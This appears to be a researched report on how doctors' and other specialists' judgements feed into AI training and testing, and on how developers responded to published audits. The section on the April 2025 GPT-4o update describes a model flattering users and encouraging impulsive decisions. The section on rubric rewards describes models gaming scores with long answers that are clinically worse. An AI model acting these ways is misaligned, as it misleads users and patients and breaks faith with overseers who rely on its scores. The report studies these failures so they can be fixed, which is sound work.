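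| Claude, personal | If the user allows it | The developer stores the whole conversation for up to five years and may train on it |
| Claude, business | Not by default | As for personal accounts, unless the plan's owner has switched the buttons off |
| Gemini, personal | If the "Keep Activity" setting is on | With the setting off, feedback also sends up to 24 hours of recent chats |

In 2025, Anthropic began asking personal users whether their chats could be used for training, according to its *Updates to our consumer terms* (2025). Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* adds that stored conversations don't include raw content from connected services such as Google Drive. If Claude misread a hospital guideline kept there, the record might not include the page that proves the error. On business plans, Anthropic lets the owner remove the rating buttons, and a hospital worried about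 patients' privacy might well do so.

Doctors and pharmacists are likely to use the accounts that contribute least to training. By default, OpenAI doesn't train on conversations in ChatGPT for Healthcare, its product for health organisations. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* reports a similar promise for a free version offered to verified American clinicians. These policies protect patients, and hospitals have good reason to want them. But they mean the conversations available for training probably come disproportionately from people at home, who are less likely to recognise a wrong dose.

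A hospital could share its findings without disclosing its patients' conversations. OpenAI lets business customers choose to share feedback and evaluation data, which it uses to measure quality and to inform later tests and training. The pharmacist's 100 dosing questions, which use invented patients and include the correct answers, would suit this arrangement well.

### How ChatGPT became a flatterer

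On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. On Sunday 27 April the company changed the system prompt in response, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the first of two public explanations, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. The second, on 2 May, attributed the problem to a combination of changes, including ones to user feedback, memory and data freshness, that had each looked beneficial on its own. One change added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It published no experiment that isolates the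 effect of the ratings, so they are a likely contributor but haven't been shown to be the sole cause.

An invented example shows how a new signal can do this. An honest answer scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.5 on user ratings, while a flattering answer scores 0.7 and 0.9. If ratings have weight *w* and the primary signal has weight 1 − *w*, the honest answer's combined score is 0.8 − 0.3*w* and the flattering answer's is 0.7 + 0.2*w*. The honest answer scores higher when *w* is below 0.2. Above that, training favours flattery, even though the primary signal hasn't changed.

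Before the release, some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. None had explicitly flagged sycophancy, and OpenAI had no test for it in its release process. The automated tests looked good and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it, so OpenAI released it. The company later called this the wrong decision.

Afterwards, OpenAI committed to treating hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a release, even when the evidence is a tester's judgement and the user tests look good. It began adding sycophancy tests to the release process, promised to give hands-on testing more weight, and planned an optional early trial for some users. Until then, it had used its hallucination tests more to track progress than to block a release. The change on hallucination matters most to specialists, because invented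 legal precedents and many wrong drug doses are hallucinations.

The episode shows how ratings can reward a fault. It doesn't show OpenAI ignoring specialists from outside computing, such as doctors or lawyers, because the expert testers were experienced model designers. Anyone could recognise the fault, which helps to explain why OpenAI reversed the update within days.

Most parents can't tell a wrong dose from a right one. Suppose 100 parents rate the answer that gives 400 milligrams, and 95 approve because it is clear and quick. Another 100 rate an answer that asks for the child's weight and suggests checking with a pharmacist, and 80 approve, so parents prefer the dangerous answer. If our pharmacist adds her thumbs-down to that answer, its approval falls only from 95% to 94%. Collecting ratings from more parents would only measure this preference more precisely.

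### How doctors' judgement becomes a score

A developer can give the pharmacist's knowledge more weight by asking her to write a rubric, a list of criteria for scoring an answer. The best-known medical example is OpenAI's HealthBench, released in May 2025. OpenAI built it with 262 physicians who between them had practised in 60 countries, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*. It contains 5,000 conversations and 48,562 criteria. Software generated some of the conversations, and others came from people trying to make models fail.

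Each criterion carries between −10 and +10 points. A language model reads the answer and decides which criteria it meets. The score is then:

score = points for all criteria met ÷ total positive points available

Harmful behaviour carries negative points, which reduce the top of the fraction but not the bottom. Any result below 0 becomes 0.

Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action*, give an example from their own company's medical assistant. A clinician writes that a patient with haemophilia has a joint bleed that won't stop, and that the patient's blood pressure is falling despite treatment with clotting factor. The assistant recommends fluids and more clotting factor but doesn't tell the clinician to call for emergency help.

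| Criterion | Points | Met? | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the user to call for help in the first sentence or two | +10 | No | 0 |
| Fails to direct the user to emergency help | −10 | Yes | −10 |
| Mentions fluid resuscitation | +7 | Yes | +7 |
| Recommends clotting factor with a specific dose | +8 | No | 0 |

The total is −3 out of a possible 25, or −0.12, so the answer scores 0. If the assistant had also told the clinician to call for help at once, the score would have been 17 ÷ 25 = 0.68. The points reflect the doctors' judgement that calling for help matters most.

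The last criterion, as Ravichandran and colleagues reproduce it, requires a specific dose but doesn't give the correct one. An answer with ten times the right amount could therefore earn all 8 points unless the grading model caught the error. OpenAI's first grader, GPT-4.1, agreed with doctors about as often as doctors agreed with each other, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*. This agreement doesn't help with errors that no criterion covers, the weakness that Draelos and colleagues had pointed out.

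*GAPS* (2025), which presents a rival benchmark, objects that the HealthBench physicians wrote and weighted criteria without a transparent rationale or a formal link to medical evidence. Its own method generates criteria from clinical guidelines. That would suit questions about drug doses, which guidelines usually settle, better than questions about how to calm a frightened parent. *Are We Grading Properly?* (2026) argues more generally that having a physician write the criteria may guarantee clinical correctness but not valid measurement.

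### Newer medical tests and one for lawyers

HealthBench Professional followed in April 2026. It covers tasks that clinicians bring to a chatbot, including consultations, documentation and medical research. About a third of its examples came from doctors looking for weaknesses, and OpenAI over-represented the hardest conversations by a factor of 3.5. GPT-5.4 scored 59.0 in ChatGPT for Clinicians and 48.1 without it, while doctors with unlimited time and internet access scored 43.7. OpenAI chose the cases and tested its own product, so the lead over doctors is less informative than the individual answers that lost points.

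*ClinConsensus* (2026) applies doctors' rubrics to Chinese medical models. It compared its own grading model with a strict version of GPT-5.1, which marked fewer criteria as met for all 11 models graded. A score therefore means little unless the reader knows which grader produced it.

OpenAI has continued to work with physicians since HealthBench, and by June 2026 they had reviewed more than 700,000 example answers, according to its *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026). The physicians describe ideal behaviour and identify failures, and OpenAI turns their feedback into rubrics. The company also reports that the rate of health answers flagged for a factual problem fell by 71% in two months. Automated monitors flagged the answers, so the figure could exclude errors that both ChatGPT and the monitors make.

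The closest counterpart in law is PRBench, a benchmark from the data company Scale AI with questions and rubrics written by legal and financial professionals. Grading legal answers requires checking outside sources more often than grading medical ones. A grader can tell from the text alone whether an answer discusses the right issue, but it must search a database to learn whether a cited case exists and is still good law. Without that search, an invented precedent could earn the points for citing authority.

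### Errors that a rubric misses

In *When Rubrics Fail*, Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how well medical rubrics catch errors. They took answers from OpenAI's o3 model and had another model insert one mistake into each, such as a wrong dose, a missed drug interaction or an invented study. They then scored the original and altered answers against the same rubric. Twelve reviewers, including five doctors and a clinical pharmacist, checked 117 of the pairs, with two reviewers for each pair. In 80% of these reviews, the reviewer judged that the error would change the patient's diagnosis or management.

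The most common result was a tie. Farrow and colleagues measured how often the original answer scored higher than its altered copy, counting each tie as half a win, so a perfect rubric would score 1 and a useless one 0.5. HealthBench scored 0.599, about what a rubric would get if, out of 100 pairs, 60 were ties, the original scored higher in 30 and the altered copy scored higher in 10. HealthBench Professional did little better than chance, probably in part because it has only about two criteria per question, compared with more than 11 in HealthBench.

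Wrong doses were among the errors the rubrics detected least well, although the clinicians agreed strongly that these errors mattered. In the paper's opening example, a hundredfold overdose leaves the score almost unchanged. A rubric's author can foresee that an answer should recommend emergency care, but can't list every wrong number a model might write.

The errors were planted, and nobody had verified that the original answers were free of mistakes, so the study doesn't measure how often real errors go undetected. Its results still mean that a developer can't infer from a good HealthBench score that its model gets doses right.

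Farrow and colleagues found that searching for evidence helped. They took 380 pairs of answers that had tied under the rubrics and used a program to check each claim against search results. The program flagged the planted error in about 78% of the pairs, but it also flagged at least one claim in 55% of the original answers, and the team couldn't tell how many of those claims were actually wrong. For doses, a pharmacist might do better with a much simpler check that compares each number with a children's formulary, the standard reference book of drugs and doses.

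### When the test becomes the reward

Engineers can test a model with a rubric without changing the model. If they also use the rubric as a reward, training pushes the model towards whatever earns points, whether or not it helps a patient. Researchers call this reward hacking, and it can happen without the model intending anything.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) gives the clearest medical example. Researchers trained a small open model, Qwen3-4B, on medical questions with rubric scores as the reward. Its score on HealthBench's case-specific criteria rose from 26.6 to 32.1. But its score fell from 54.1 to 26.0 on criteria that groups of physicians had agreed on and the researchers had kept out of training. These criteria cover whether an answer gets the main decision right, for instance by stating an emergency referral clearly.

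The trained model was given only the message "My baby has a fever". It wrote almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for the case, one of which was not to bury the referral in a long text.

The researchers attribute part of the problem to scoring answers by adding up points. In a hypothetical rubric with ten one-point criteria, an answer that omits "take the baby to hospital now" but covers fluids, clothing, thermometers and six other topics scores 0.9 out of 1. The hospital advice earns the same as a reminder about fluids, although the advice takes clinical judgement and the reminder is easy to produce. The team found this incentive before any training, by editing answers to 300 clinical cases. Naming one more relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by 0.9 points, about as much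 as a harmless paraphrase changed it.

Their remedy groups related criteria and gives points for a group only if the answer meets all of them. If the hospital advice shares a group with four other criteria, the score of the long answer above drops from 0.9 to 0.5. Each group also has a condition that cancels its points, such as delaying urgent care. A model trained this way scored 36.8 on the physicians' criteria, better than 26.0 but well below the 54.1 of the untrained model, which gave more cautious and less complete answers.

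Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, found two other causes, the first of which is a poor grader. They trained a model with GPT-4o-mini as the grader and compared the grader's decisions with those of three stronger models. Among the medical criteria that the model had newly learned to satisfy, the share that all three stronger graders rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training. Often GPT-4o-mini had accepted an answer that met only one of a criterion's two requirements. With a better grader, the share stayed between 15% and 21%.

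The second cause is a gap in the rubric. Even when the model was trained with the better grader, judges who used the rubric preferred the trained model, while judges who saw only the answers preferred the original. The rubric listed many things to mention, so training rewarded the model for mentioning them, and its answers became more complete but less accurate, less concise and less relevant.

The two papers disagree about how much of the damage comes from missing criteria. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, grouping the same criteria without rewording them recovered about a third of the loss, which shows that the way points are added matters. Most of the loss remains unexplained, and Mahmoud and colleagues may well be right about that part. Length alone is a poor explanation, because cutting the answers by 42% barely helped.

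Specialists may do more good by writing example answers than by writing rewards. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* reports that when the model was trained on ready-made answers from the same collection, without reinforcement learning, it scored higher than the untrained model on the physicians' criteria, but its score on a medical exam fell from 65.2 to 59.5. *RubricArmor* (2026) describes other remedies, such as randomly dropping some criteria at each training step so that the rubric keeps changing.

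All of this evidence comes from small and mid-sized open models, and AI graders did nearly all the judging. OpenAI describes its doctors' rubrics mainly as a way to measure answers, and hasn't shown whether it uses them as rewards for ChatGPT. It does seem aware of the danger of long answers, since its newer HealthBench evaluations penalise length.

### Specialists for hire

Developers often find specialists through data companies such as Scale AI, Surge AI and Mercor, which recruit professionals to write and grade material for AI training. A lawyer on such a project might write a difficult question with a correct answer and a rubric, or grade a model's answers to other lawyers' questions. The pay matters because a busy lawyer or pharmacist otherwise has no reason to spend hours explaining mistakes to a software company.

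Outsiders know little about how much specialist work developers buy. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* lists third-party partners and human trainers among its data sources. The company may also send selected user content to outside firms for annotation, but it doesn't name them. Most of the contracts are confidential, so outsiders can't check how many pharmacists a developer has hired, what instructions they received, or whether anyone has paid for 1,000 questions about children's doses.

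Models also help write much of the material described as expert. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), an influential paper on this kind of training, used OpenAI's models to write medical rubrics of seven to 20 items from reference answers, because rubrics written by people were scarce. This costs far less than hiring doctors. But a model that confuses daily totals with single doses could write that error into a criterion, and training would then reward it.

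Even at OpenAI's scale, specialists have time to review only a tiny fraction of ChatGPT's health answers. The company wrote in June 2026 that a physician reviews a new answer every few minutes. At one every three minutes, that is about 3,400 a week, while ChatGPT handles billions of health messages a week. Doctors see fewer than one in 290,000, even if every reviewed answer came from real use. Their influence depends on which answers they see and on whether engineers can turn a few of their judgements into a rule that applies to many answers.

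### Who chooses which failures to cover?

In HealthBench, OpenAI sorted the conversations into seven themes: emergency referrals, asking for missing context, global health, working with health data, adapting to the reader's expertise, uncertainty, and depth of answer. Drug doses aren't a theme, although a response can lose accuracy points for a wrong dose under any of them. A pharmacist would probably have chosen different themes, but OpenAI's choice is defensible because a missed emergency can kill, and Draelos and colleagues found that failing to ask for context was the most common problem.

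Doctors have more influence when they look for failures themselves, as they did for a third of HealthBench Professional. Before OpenAI released ChatGPT for Clinicians, doctors also tested it in 6,924 conversations during their daily work and judged 99.6% of the answers safe and accurate. The remaining 28 or so would make good failure reports, because the doctors knew the setting and OpenAI had the full conversation.

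OpenAI doesn't list published failures among the sources it describes for its health tests. Its doctors may know the literature and draw on it, but the company doesn't mention searching journals for failures to turn into questions. The articles may not reach the model as training text either, because OpenAI doesn't intentionally gather web pages from behind paywalls. That would exclude many journal articles unless a publisher has licensed them.

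Farrow and colleagues show what such a step could look like. They drew their 13 types of error from published studies of medical chatbots and revised the list with a panel of clinicians. When they added criteria for these errors to HealthBench rubrics, the grader caught 91% of invented evidence, 86% of needless referrals to urgent care and 62% of wrong treatments. It also marked some real studies as invented, particularly those published after its training ended. A legal grader could make the same mistake with a recent judgment. Still, the experiment is good evidence that published reports of failures can improve a test, provided someone at the developer is asked to use them.

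Paying specialists doesn't guarantee that developers listen to them. Sambasivan and Veeraraghavan (2022), in *The Deskilling of Domain Expertise in AI Development*, interviewed 68 developers building AI for places with few resources. The developers treated experts such as farmers and radiologists as data collectors and gave them standardised, repetitive tasks. When the data was poor, they tended to blame the experts, whom they saw as lazy, corrupt or non-compliant. In the pharmacist's case, a developer with this attitude would ask her to mark answers right or wrong, and might treat a long note about daily totals as a failure to follow instructions.

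The study covers only the developers' side and predates ChatGPT, so it can't show how the largest companies treat doctors now. *What Makes An Expert?* (2024), a review of 112 papers about building machine-learning systems, found a similar pattern. Researchers often left "expert" undefined and used experts mainly for textbook knowledge, for example by having them label data. They rarely sought knowledge from outside formal education and professional certification, so they could easily miss what a nurse has learned about how parents misread a dosing label.

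OpenAI's work with physicians suggests that specialists can do much more than label data. Its doctors describe ideal answers, write criteria and look for failures. However, this evidence comes from the company itself and covers only what the doctors contribute. OpenAI hasn't said whether they can add a new theme to a test, or whether their objection alone would delay a release.

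## What changed after developers were told of a failure?

Developers publish little about what they do with specialists' reports, so outsiders mostly have to judge from the products. The best evidence comes from researchers who found a fault, told the developer and later tested the product again. Even then, a better result doesn't prove that the report caused it.

### What a second test can show

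Suppose the pharmacist has sent a developer her 50 questions about drugs whose guidelines give the dose as a daily total. The chatbot got 11 of them wrong. Six months later she asks the new version the same questions, and it gets two wrong. The chatbot has probably improved on these questions. But if the developer trained the model on them, it may still double the dose of a drug she never asked about. She can check this with a second set of questions that she hasn't sent to the developer.

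If the chatbot does better on both sets, it may have stopped confusing daily totals with single doses. But her report may not be the reason, because every chatbot may have become better at arithmetic that year. To find out, she would have to test a rival chatbot, whose developer never saw her report, on both dates. If the rival's errors fell from 11 to 8, general progress might account for three of the nine errors the first chatbot stopped making, and her report for up to six.

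The pharmacist should also rerun all 50 questions, not just the 11 the chatbot got wrong, because its answers vary. If the old version had a 22% chance of getting each question wrong, a second run on those 11 would produce only two or three errors, even if nobody had changed the model. That drop of nearly 80% would be due entirely to chance.

### Face analysis, with and without an audit

In May 2017 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial programs, made by Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii, that classify a face as male or female. They used photographs of members of parliament, roughly balanced between men and women and between lighter and darker skin. All three programs did worst on darker-skinned women. On 19 December 2017 the researchers sent the companies the resulting paper, *Gender Shades*, with the company names removed. The New York Times reported the findings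 52 days later and linked to a version that named the companies.

IBM released a new version of its program 66 days after the December notice, Microsoft after 189 days and Megvii after 190. Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in August 2018, adding Amazon and a smaller company, Kairos (*Actionable Auditing*, 2019).

| Company | In the first audit? | Overall error, 2017 | Overall error, 2018 | Gap between best and worst group, 2017 | Gap, 2018 |
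|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 6.2% | 0.5% | 20.8 points | 1.5 points |
| IBM | Yes | 12.1% | 4.4% | 34.4 points | 16.7 points |
| Megvii | Yes | 9.9% | 1.6% | 33.7 points | 3.6 points |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 6.6% | Not tested | 22.5 points |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 8.7% | Not tested | 31.4 points |

IBM and Microsoft both mentioned *Gender Shades* when they announced their updates, so the audit reached them, but it is less clear how much of the improvement it caused. In 2018, Amazon and Kairos, which the audit had not named, had gaps like those the named companies had before the audit. This fits the idea that companies act when someone names them. But nobody had tested Amazon or Kairos in 2017, so they could have been improving just as quickly from a worse start. Raji and Buolamwini say the data can't rule this out.

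The pattern of improvement also leaves open whether the audit led to it. Error rates for darker-skinned women fell by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points, while those for lighter-skinned men fell by at most 0.3 points. This looks like a response to the audit's main finding, but any general improvement would also have helped darker-skinned women most, because the programs had made hardly any errors on lighter-skinned men.

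Who does the retesting also matters. IBM ran its own copy of the test, counted only the answers in which its program was more than 99% confident, and reported an error rate of 3.46% for darker-skinned women. Raji and Buolamwini measured 16.97%. A program might reasonably decline to answer when unsure, but IBM's customers would have needed to know how often that happened.

For *Saving Face*, Raji, Gebru and colleagues (2020) used a new set of photographs of 80 celebrities in October 2019 to see whether the companies had fixed more than the audit had tested. By then Amazon had also been publicly audited, in *Actionable Auditing*, and had updated its program. The gap in gender classification accuracy between the best and worst groups was 0.25 percentage points for Microsoft and 0.50 for Amazon. With 400 photographs in each group, Microsoft's gap amounts to one photograph. Clarifai, which neither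 audit had covered, had a gap of 19.1 points.

The small gaps on new faces suggest that Microsoft and Amazon hadn't merely tuned their programs to the parliamentarians. Their gaps in estimating age were much larger, at 29.5 points for Microsoft and 29.1 for Amazon, compared with 11.2 for Clarifai. Raji and colleagues suspect that audits may push companies to correct only the task that the public is watching. That is plausible, but all three programs were much less accurate at estimating age than at classifying gender, which leaves more room for large gaps. Age estimation also hadn't been tested earlier, so we can't tell whether those gaps had shrunk.

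### A fix that the researchers helped to design

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined an algorithm that used patients' expected costs as a stand-in for how ill they were. Patients above the 97th percentile of risk qualified automatically for extra care. At that cut-off, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8. The team estimated that removing the disparity would have raised the proportion of selected patients who were Black from 17.7% to 46.5%.

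The researchers first contacted the algorithm's manufacturer after finishing their analysis. The manufacturer repeated the analysis on its own data from about 3.7 million patients and found the same bias. At equal risk scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than white patients. Together, they then tested a version that predicted a combination of health and cost instead of cost alone, keeping the patients, input data and training method the same. The excess fell to 7,758 conditions, a reduction of 84%.

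The only change was to what the algorithm predicted, so there is little doubt that this reduced the bias. The report's influence is equally clear, because its authors proposed the change. Outsiders are less certain about what reduced the bias in the face-analysis companies' products and whether a report influenced those changes.

But the 84% reduction in bias was measured in a prototype. When the paper appeared in October 2019, the team and the manufacturer still only intended to include improvements in a future version of the product. The result therefore shows that the manufacturer could reduce the bias, but it isn't evidence that any hospital's patients benefited. Obermeyer and colleagues also warn that other developers may not be so cooperative.

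The paper didn't name the manufacturer, which had begun working on the problem before the publicity. The company had received a diagnosis it could check against its own records, and being approached privately may have made the fault easier to admit.

### Epic's sepsis model

Epic sells the medical-record software that many American hospitals use. The software includes a model that warns staff when a patient may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In June 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan published an outside test on nearly 30,000 of the university's patients. (Epic is the maker whose indirect response Richards and colleagues described.)

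The model's area under the curve was 0.63, meaning that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis had a 63% chance of receiving a higher risk score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing would give 50%. At an alert threshold within Epic's recommended range, the model missed two-thirds of sepsis patients and still raised alerts on 18% of all hospital patients.

Epic disputed the study, Jercich reports in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. Epic said the researchers had used a hypothetical set-up without the tuning a hospital should do first, and had picked a low threshold, which would suit a team that wants to check many patients. Doctors and nurses on a ward could set a higher threshold and get fewer false alarms.

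The objection about the threshold is weak, because the area under the curve accounts for every possible threshold, and a higher one would have missed even more than two-thirds of the cases. The objection about tuning is stronger, because a model can do badly in one hospital and well in another. Epic added that the model would probably have identified 183 patients whom staff might otherwise have missed. These appear to be the 7% of sepsis cases that the researchers had presented as a disappointing result.

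Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, attributed much of the disagreement to Epic's definition of sepsis. He explains in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic had relied on hospitals' billing for sepsis, which varies between hospitals. In September, Epic (2021) pointed to a more favourable study, in which its warning system led to faster antibiotic treatment.

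Epic released a replacement in 2022. The company told Becker's Hospital Review that development had begun in February 2021, four months before the Michigan study came out (*Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*, 2022). If so, the published study can't have prompted the work. Epic might have heard about the results earlier, since the researchers' data ended in October 2019, but Epic didn't mention this in its account.

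The study may still have shaped the new model. Epic adopted Sepsis-3, the international consensus definition, which dealt with Singh's criticism. But Epic says doctors from leading healthcare organisations helped it choose the definition, and it had good reason to adopt an international standard regardless of the Michigan paper. Each hospital can also tune the new model on its own past patients, as Epic had said the researchers should have done.

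Some of the same researchers later tested the replacement. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) covered 227,091 hospital visits in four American health systems. The old and new versions scored the same patients at the same time, but staff saw alerts only from the new one.

| Measure | Old version | New version |
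|---|---|---|
| Area under the curve, across the four systems | 0.65 to 0.84 | 0.82 to 0.92 |
| Share of flagged patients who had sepsis, with the threshold set to catch 60% of cases | 7% to 14% | 13% to 26% |

Running the versions side by side mattered because scores varied widely between hospitals. The old version's highest score (0.84) was better than the new version's lowest (0.82), so a researcher who tested the old version in one hospital and the new version in another could have concluded that Epic had made the model worse.

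The comparison does favour the new version in a few ways. All four health systems had tuned it on their own patients, though this matters less to a hospital choosing between the two versions, since the tuning comes with the new product. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* adds that Epic trained the new version on Sepsis-3, the definition that Wong and colleagues used to decide who had sepsis. The alerts could also have affected the result, because an alert may prompt a doctor to order antibiotics and a blood culture, which the study used to help identify sepsis. Wong and colleagues found that sepsis rates had stayed close to their earlier levels, so this effect was probably small.

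False alarms remain a problem with the improved model. Staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts to find one patient who develops sepsis within the next 12 hours. In August 2025, four years after the Michigan study, 95 healthcare organisations used the new version, while more than 100 still used the original.

### Invented text in Whisper

In 2024 Koenecke and colleagues reported that Whisper, OpenAI's speech-to-text system, sometimes adds sentences nobody said. They had used it to transcribe more than 13,000 clips from AphasiaBank, a collection for research on a disorder that impairs language. According to *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026), about 1% of the transcripts contained invented phrases or sentences, and 38% of those inventions were harmful, for instance because they described violence or implied a false authority. Recordings with long pauses had more inventions, according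 to *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026).

Published results differ widely on how often large-v3, one of the newer versions of Whisper, invents text for recordings without speech. This fault should be easy to retest, because the correct transcript is empty and any word is an error. One team found invented text for 40.3% of such recordings, while Aparin, Popov and colleagues (2026) found it for 86.9% in *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*.

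The 1% figure comes from recordings of people talking, while the 40.3% and 86.9% figures come from different collections of noise, music or silence. Comparing them therefore doesn't show whether the fault in Whisper has become more or less common since Koenecke and colleagues reported it. The figures do show that the fault persists in large-v3, but they don't connect any change at OpenAI to that report.

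Aparin and colleagues reduced the rate from 86.9% to 27.3% by adjusting the model's internal activity as it processed the sound. They could do this because OpenAI lets anyone download and modify Whisper. But this also makes a fault harder to remove, because a hospital running an old copy keeps the fault until someone there replaces it, even if OpenAI releases a corrected version. Other developers have also trained models such as Distil-Whisper and Kotoba-Whisper on Whisper's transcripts, and those models may have learned to invent text too.

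### Emergency advice from ChatGPT Health

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health on 7 January 2026. *Nature Medicine* published an outside test of it 47 days later, which is unusually fast for medical research on chatbots. Mount Sinai, the researchers' institution, calls the test the first independent safety evaluation of the product in its announcement, *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage*.

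*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* describes a test of the chatbot on 60 cases that clinicians wrote from 21 areas of medicine. The researchers ran each case under 16 conditions, which gave 960 answers. In the cases that clinicians regarded as emergencies, ChatGPT Health recommended care that wasn't urgent enough 52% of the time. Some of these patients had diabetic ketoacidosis, a complication of diabetes that can kill within days. The OECD's monitor lists the study as an incident in *Study Finds ChatGPT Health AI Fails in Emergency Medical Triage* (2026), although the patients were fictional.

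OpenAI replied that the study didn't reflect how people typically use the product, according to *ChatGPT Health Under-Triaged 52% of Emergencies*, a blog post by iatroX, which sells medical AI. People are supposed to add details by answering follow-up questions. OpenAI also said the product was still in limited release and that the company was working on safety and reliability.

Like Epic, OpenAI objected that the test didn't match real use. It has a point, since a doctor would also ask questions before deciding. But a person with a dangerous condition may stop reading after the first answer, so that answer should tell them to get help. The defence also holds only if the chatbot asks the right questions, which earlier chatbots often failed to do. Researchers could test OpenAI's claim by having people play the patients and answer whatever the chatbot asks. Healthcare Brew (2026) mentions an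 earlier British study with a different design, in which general-purpose chatbots also misjudged urgency most of the time.

OpenAI announced in June 2026 that flagged factual problems had fallen by 71%, but that isn't evidence of a response to the study, because telling someone with a dangerous condition to see a doctor tomorrow may involve no factual error. The study has received a reply, but no one has confirmed that the advice on emergencies has improved. That would require testing the current version on the 960 prompts and on new cases that OpenAI has never seen.

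### From a psychiatrist's warning to a change in ChatGPT

In August 2023 the Danish psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard published an editorial in *Schizophrenia Bulletin* because he feared that chatbots could trigger delusions in people prone to them. The idea came from using ChatGPT himself, and he calls it a gut feeling in Aarhus University's *Professor sees urgent need for research on AI chatbots*. He had no patient, harmful conversation or specific model version to report. An engineer who read the editorial would have had no failure to reproduce, but could have written test conversations with an imaginary user who was losing touch with reality.

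In April 2025 OpenAI released the flattering version of GPT-4o and withdrew it within days. Over the following months, journalists described people who had developed delusions during long conversations with chatbots. Østergaard returned to the subject in July with *Generative Artificial Intelligence Chatbots and Delusions: From Guesswork to Emerging Cases* (Østergaard, 2025), which the journal accepted two days after receiving it. Another editorial, *Chatbots and delusions*, acknowledges that the 2023 concern was speculation but says that several reported cases have since supported it, one of them fatal. The Danish search of psychiatric notes then added 38 cases.

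In August 2025, the parents of a 16-year-old who had died by suicide sued OpenAI over his conversations with ChatGPT. Seven more lawsuits followed in November, some of them about delusions.

OpenAI announced its main changes between those dates, in October 2025. It said that it had worked with more than 170 mental-health experts to help ChatGPT recognise distress and respond better. For conversations involving psychosis, mania and similar emergencies, it reported three results:

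| How OpenAI measured the change | Compared with | Fall in unsatisfactory answers |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate from real conversations | GPT-5 before the update | 65% |
| Automated test on difficult conversations | GPT-5 before the update | 89% (from 73% of answers to 8%) |
| Clinicians' ratings of difficult conversations | GPT-4o | 39% |

All three figures show an improvement, so ChatGPT's answers probably improved by the standards that OpenAI and its clinicians had set, but the size of the improvement is much less certain. The clinicians reported the smallest gain, but they were comparing the new version with an older model, so their figure doesn't contradict the others. None of these figures shows whether fewer people became ill. To find that out, someone would have to follow patients, perhaps by repeating the Danish search after the change.

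The 2023 editorial described the right danger 26 months before the update, but that does not show that anyone at OpenAI had read it. The company credited the clinicians it had consulted, not the editorial. Some of those clinicians may well have known Østergaard's work, and the lawsuits could eventually bring out internal documents that mention it. A citation in a system card or an invitation to Østergaard to advise OpenAI would also be evidence that the warning had reached the company.

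Other explanations are closer in time. By October 2025 OpenAI had been through an embarrassing withdrawal, months of bad press and a lawsuit over a death. It could also look for signs of delusions in its own users' conversations. Any of these would give a company a stronger reason to act than a speculative editorial would. (The November lawsuits can't explain the October changes, though lawyers may already have been preparing them.)

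The editorial may still have helped indirectly. *ChatGPT psychosis?* (Dolan, 2025) is a news story built around Østergaard's prediction, and doctors who knew of his hypothesis may have been quicker to ask patients about chatbots. If so, the warning reached OpenAI through newspapers and clinicians, which citation counts would not show.

### Do the confirmed fixes have anything in common?

| Case | How the developer learned of the fault | Response | Who measured any improvement | Main rival explanation |
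|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face analysis | The researchers sent their paper; the press followed | New versions after 66 to 190 days | The researchers, with the original photographs | General progress |
| Patients' risk scores | The researchers contacted the manufacturer | A joint prototype before publication | The manufacturer, on its own data | Almost none for the prototype |
| Epic's sepsis model | A published study, or possibly earlier criticism | A public objection, then a new version in 2022 | Outside researchers, with both versions side by side | Epic had already begun the work |
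| Whisper | Published research | No change clearly linked to the report | Outsiders, on different recordings | Differences between the recordings |
| ChatGPT Health | A published study | A public objection and a promise to improve | No matching retest | Not applicable |
| Chatbots and delusions | Unclear for the editorial; press and a lawsuit later | Changes 26 months after the editorial | OpenAI and its clinicians | Press, legal pressure and OpenAI's own data |

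The face-analysis programs, the risk scores and Epic's model have the best evidence of improvement. In each case the researchers reported an error rate or a measured gap, so a later team could compare its results with that number. Once someone had decided what counted as a correct answer, a computer could do the scoring without a panel of doctors having to read hundreds of replies.

Naming the product doesn't seem essential, because the paper on risk scores left out the manufacturer's name. Direct contact clearly helped in that case, and it gave the face-analysis companies several weeks' notice. There is no sign, however, that the Michigan researchers approached Epic before publishing. All three cases became well known, but most of the publicity about the risk scores came after the manufacturer had begun to cooperate, so publicity can't explain its decision to do so.

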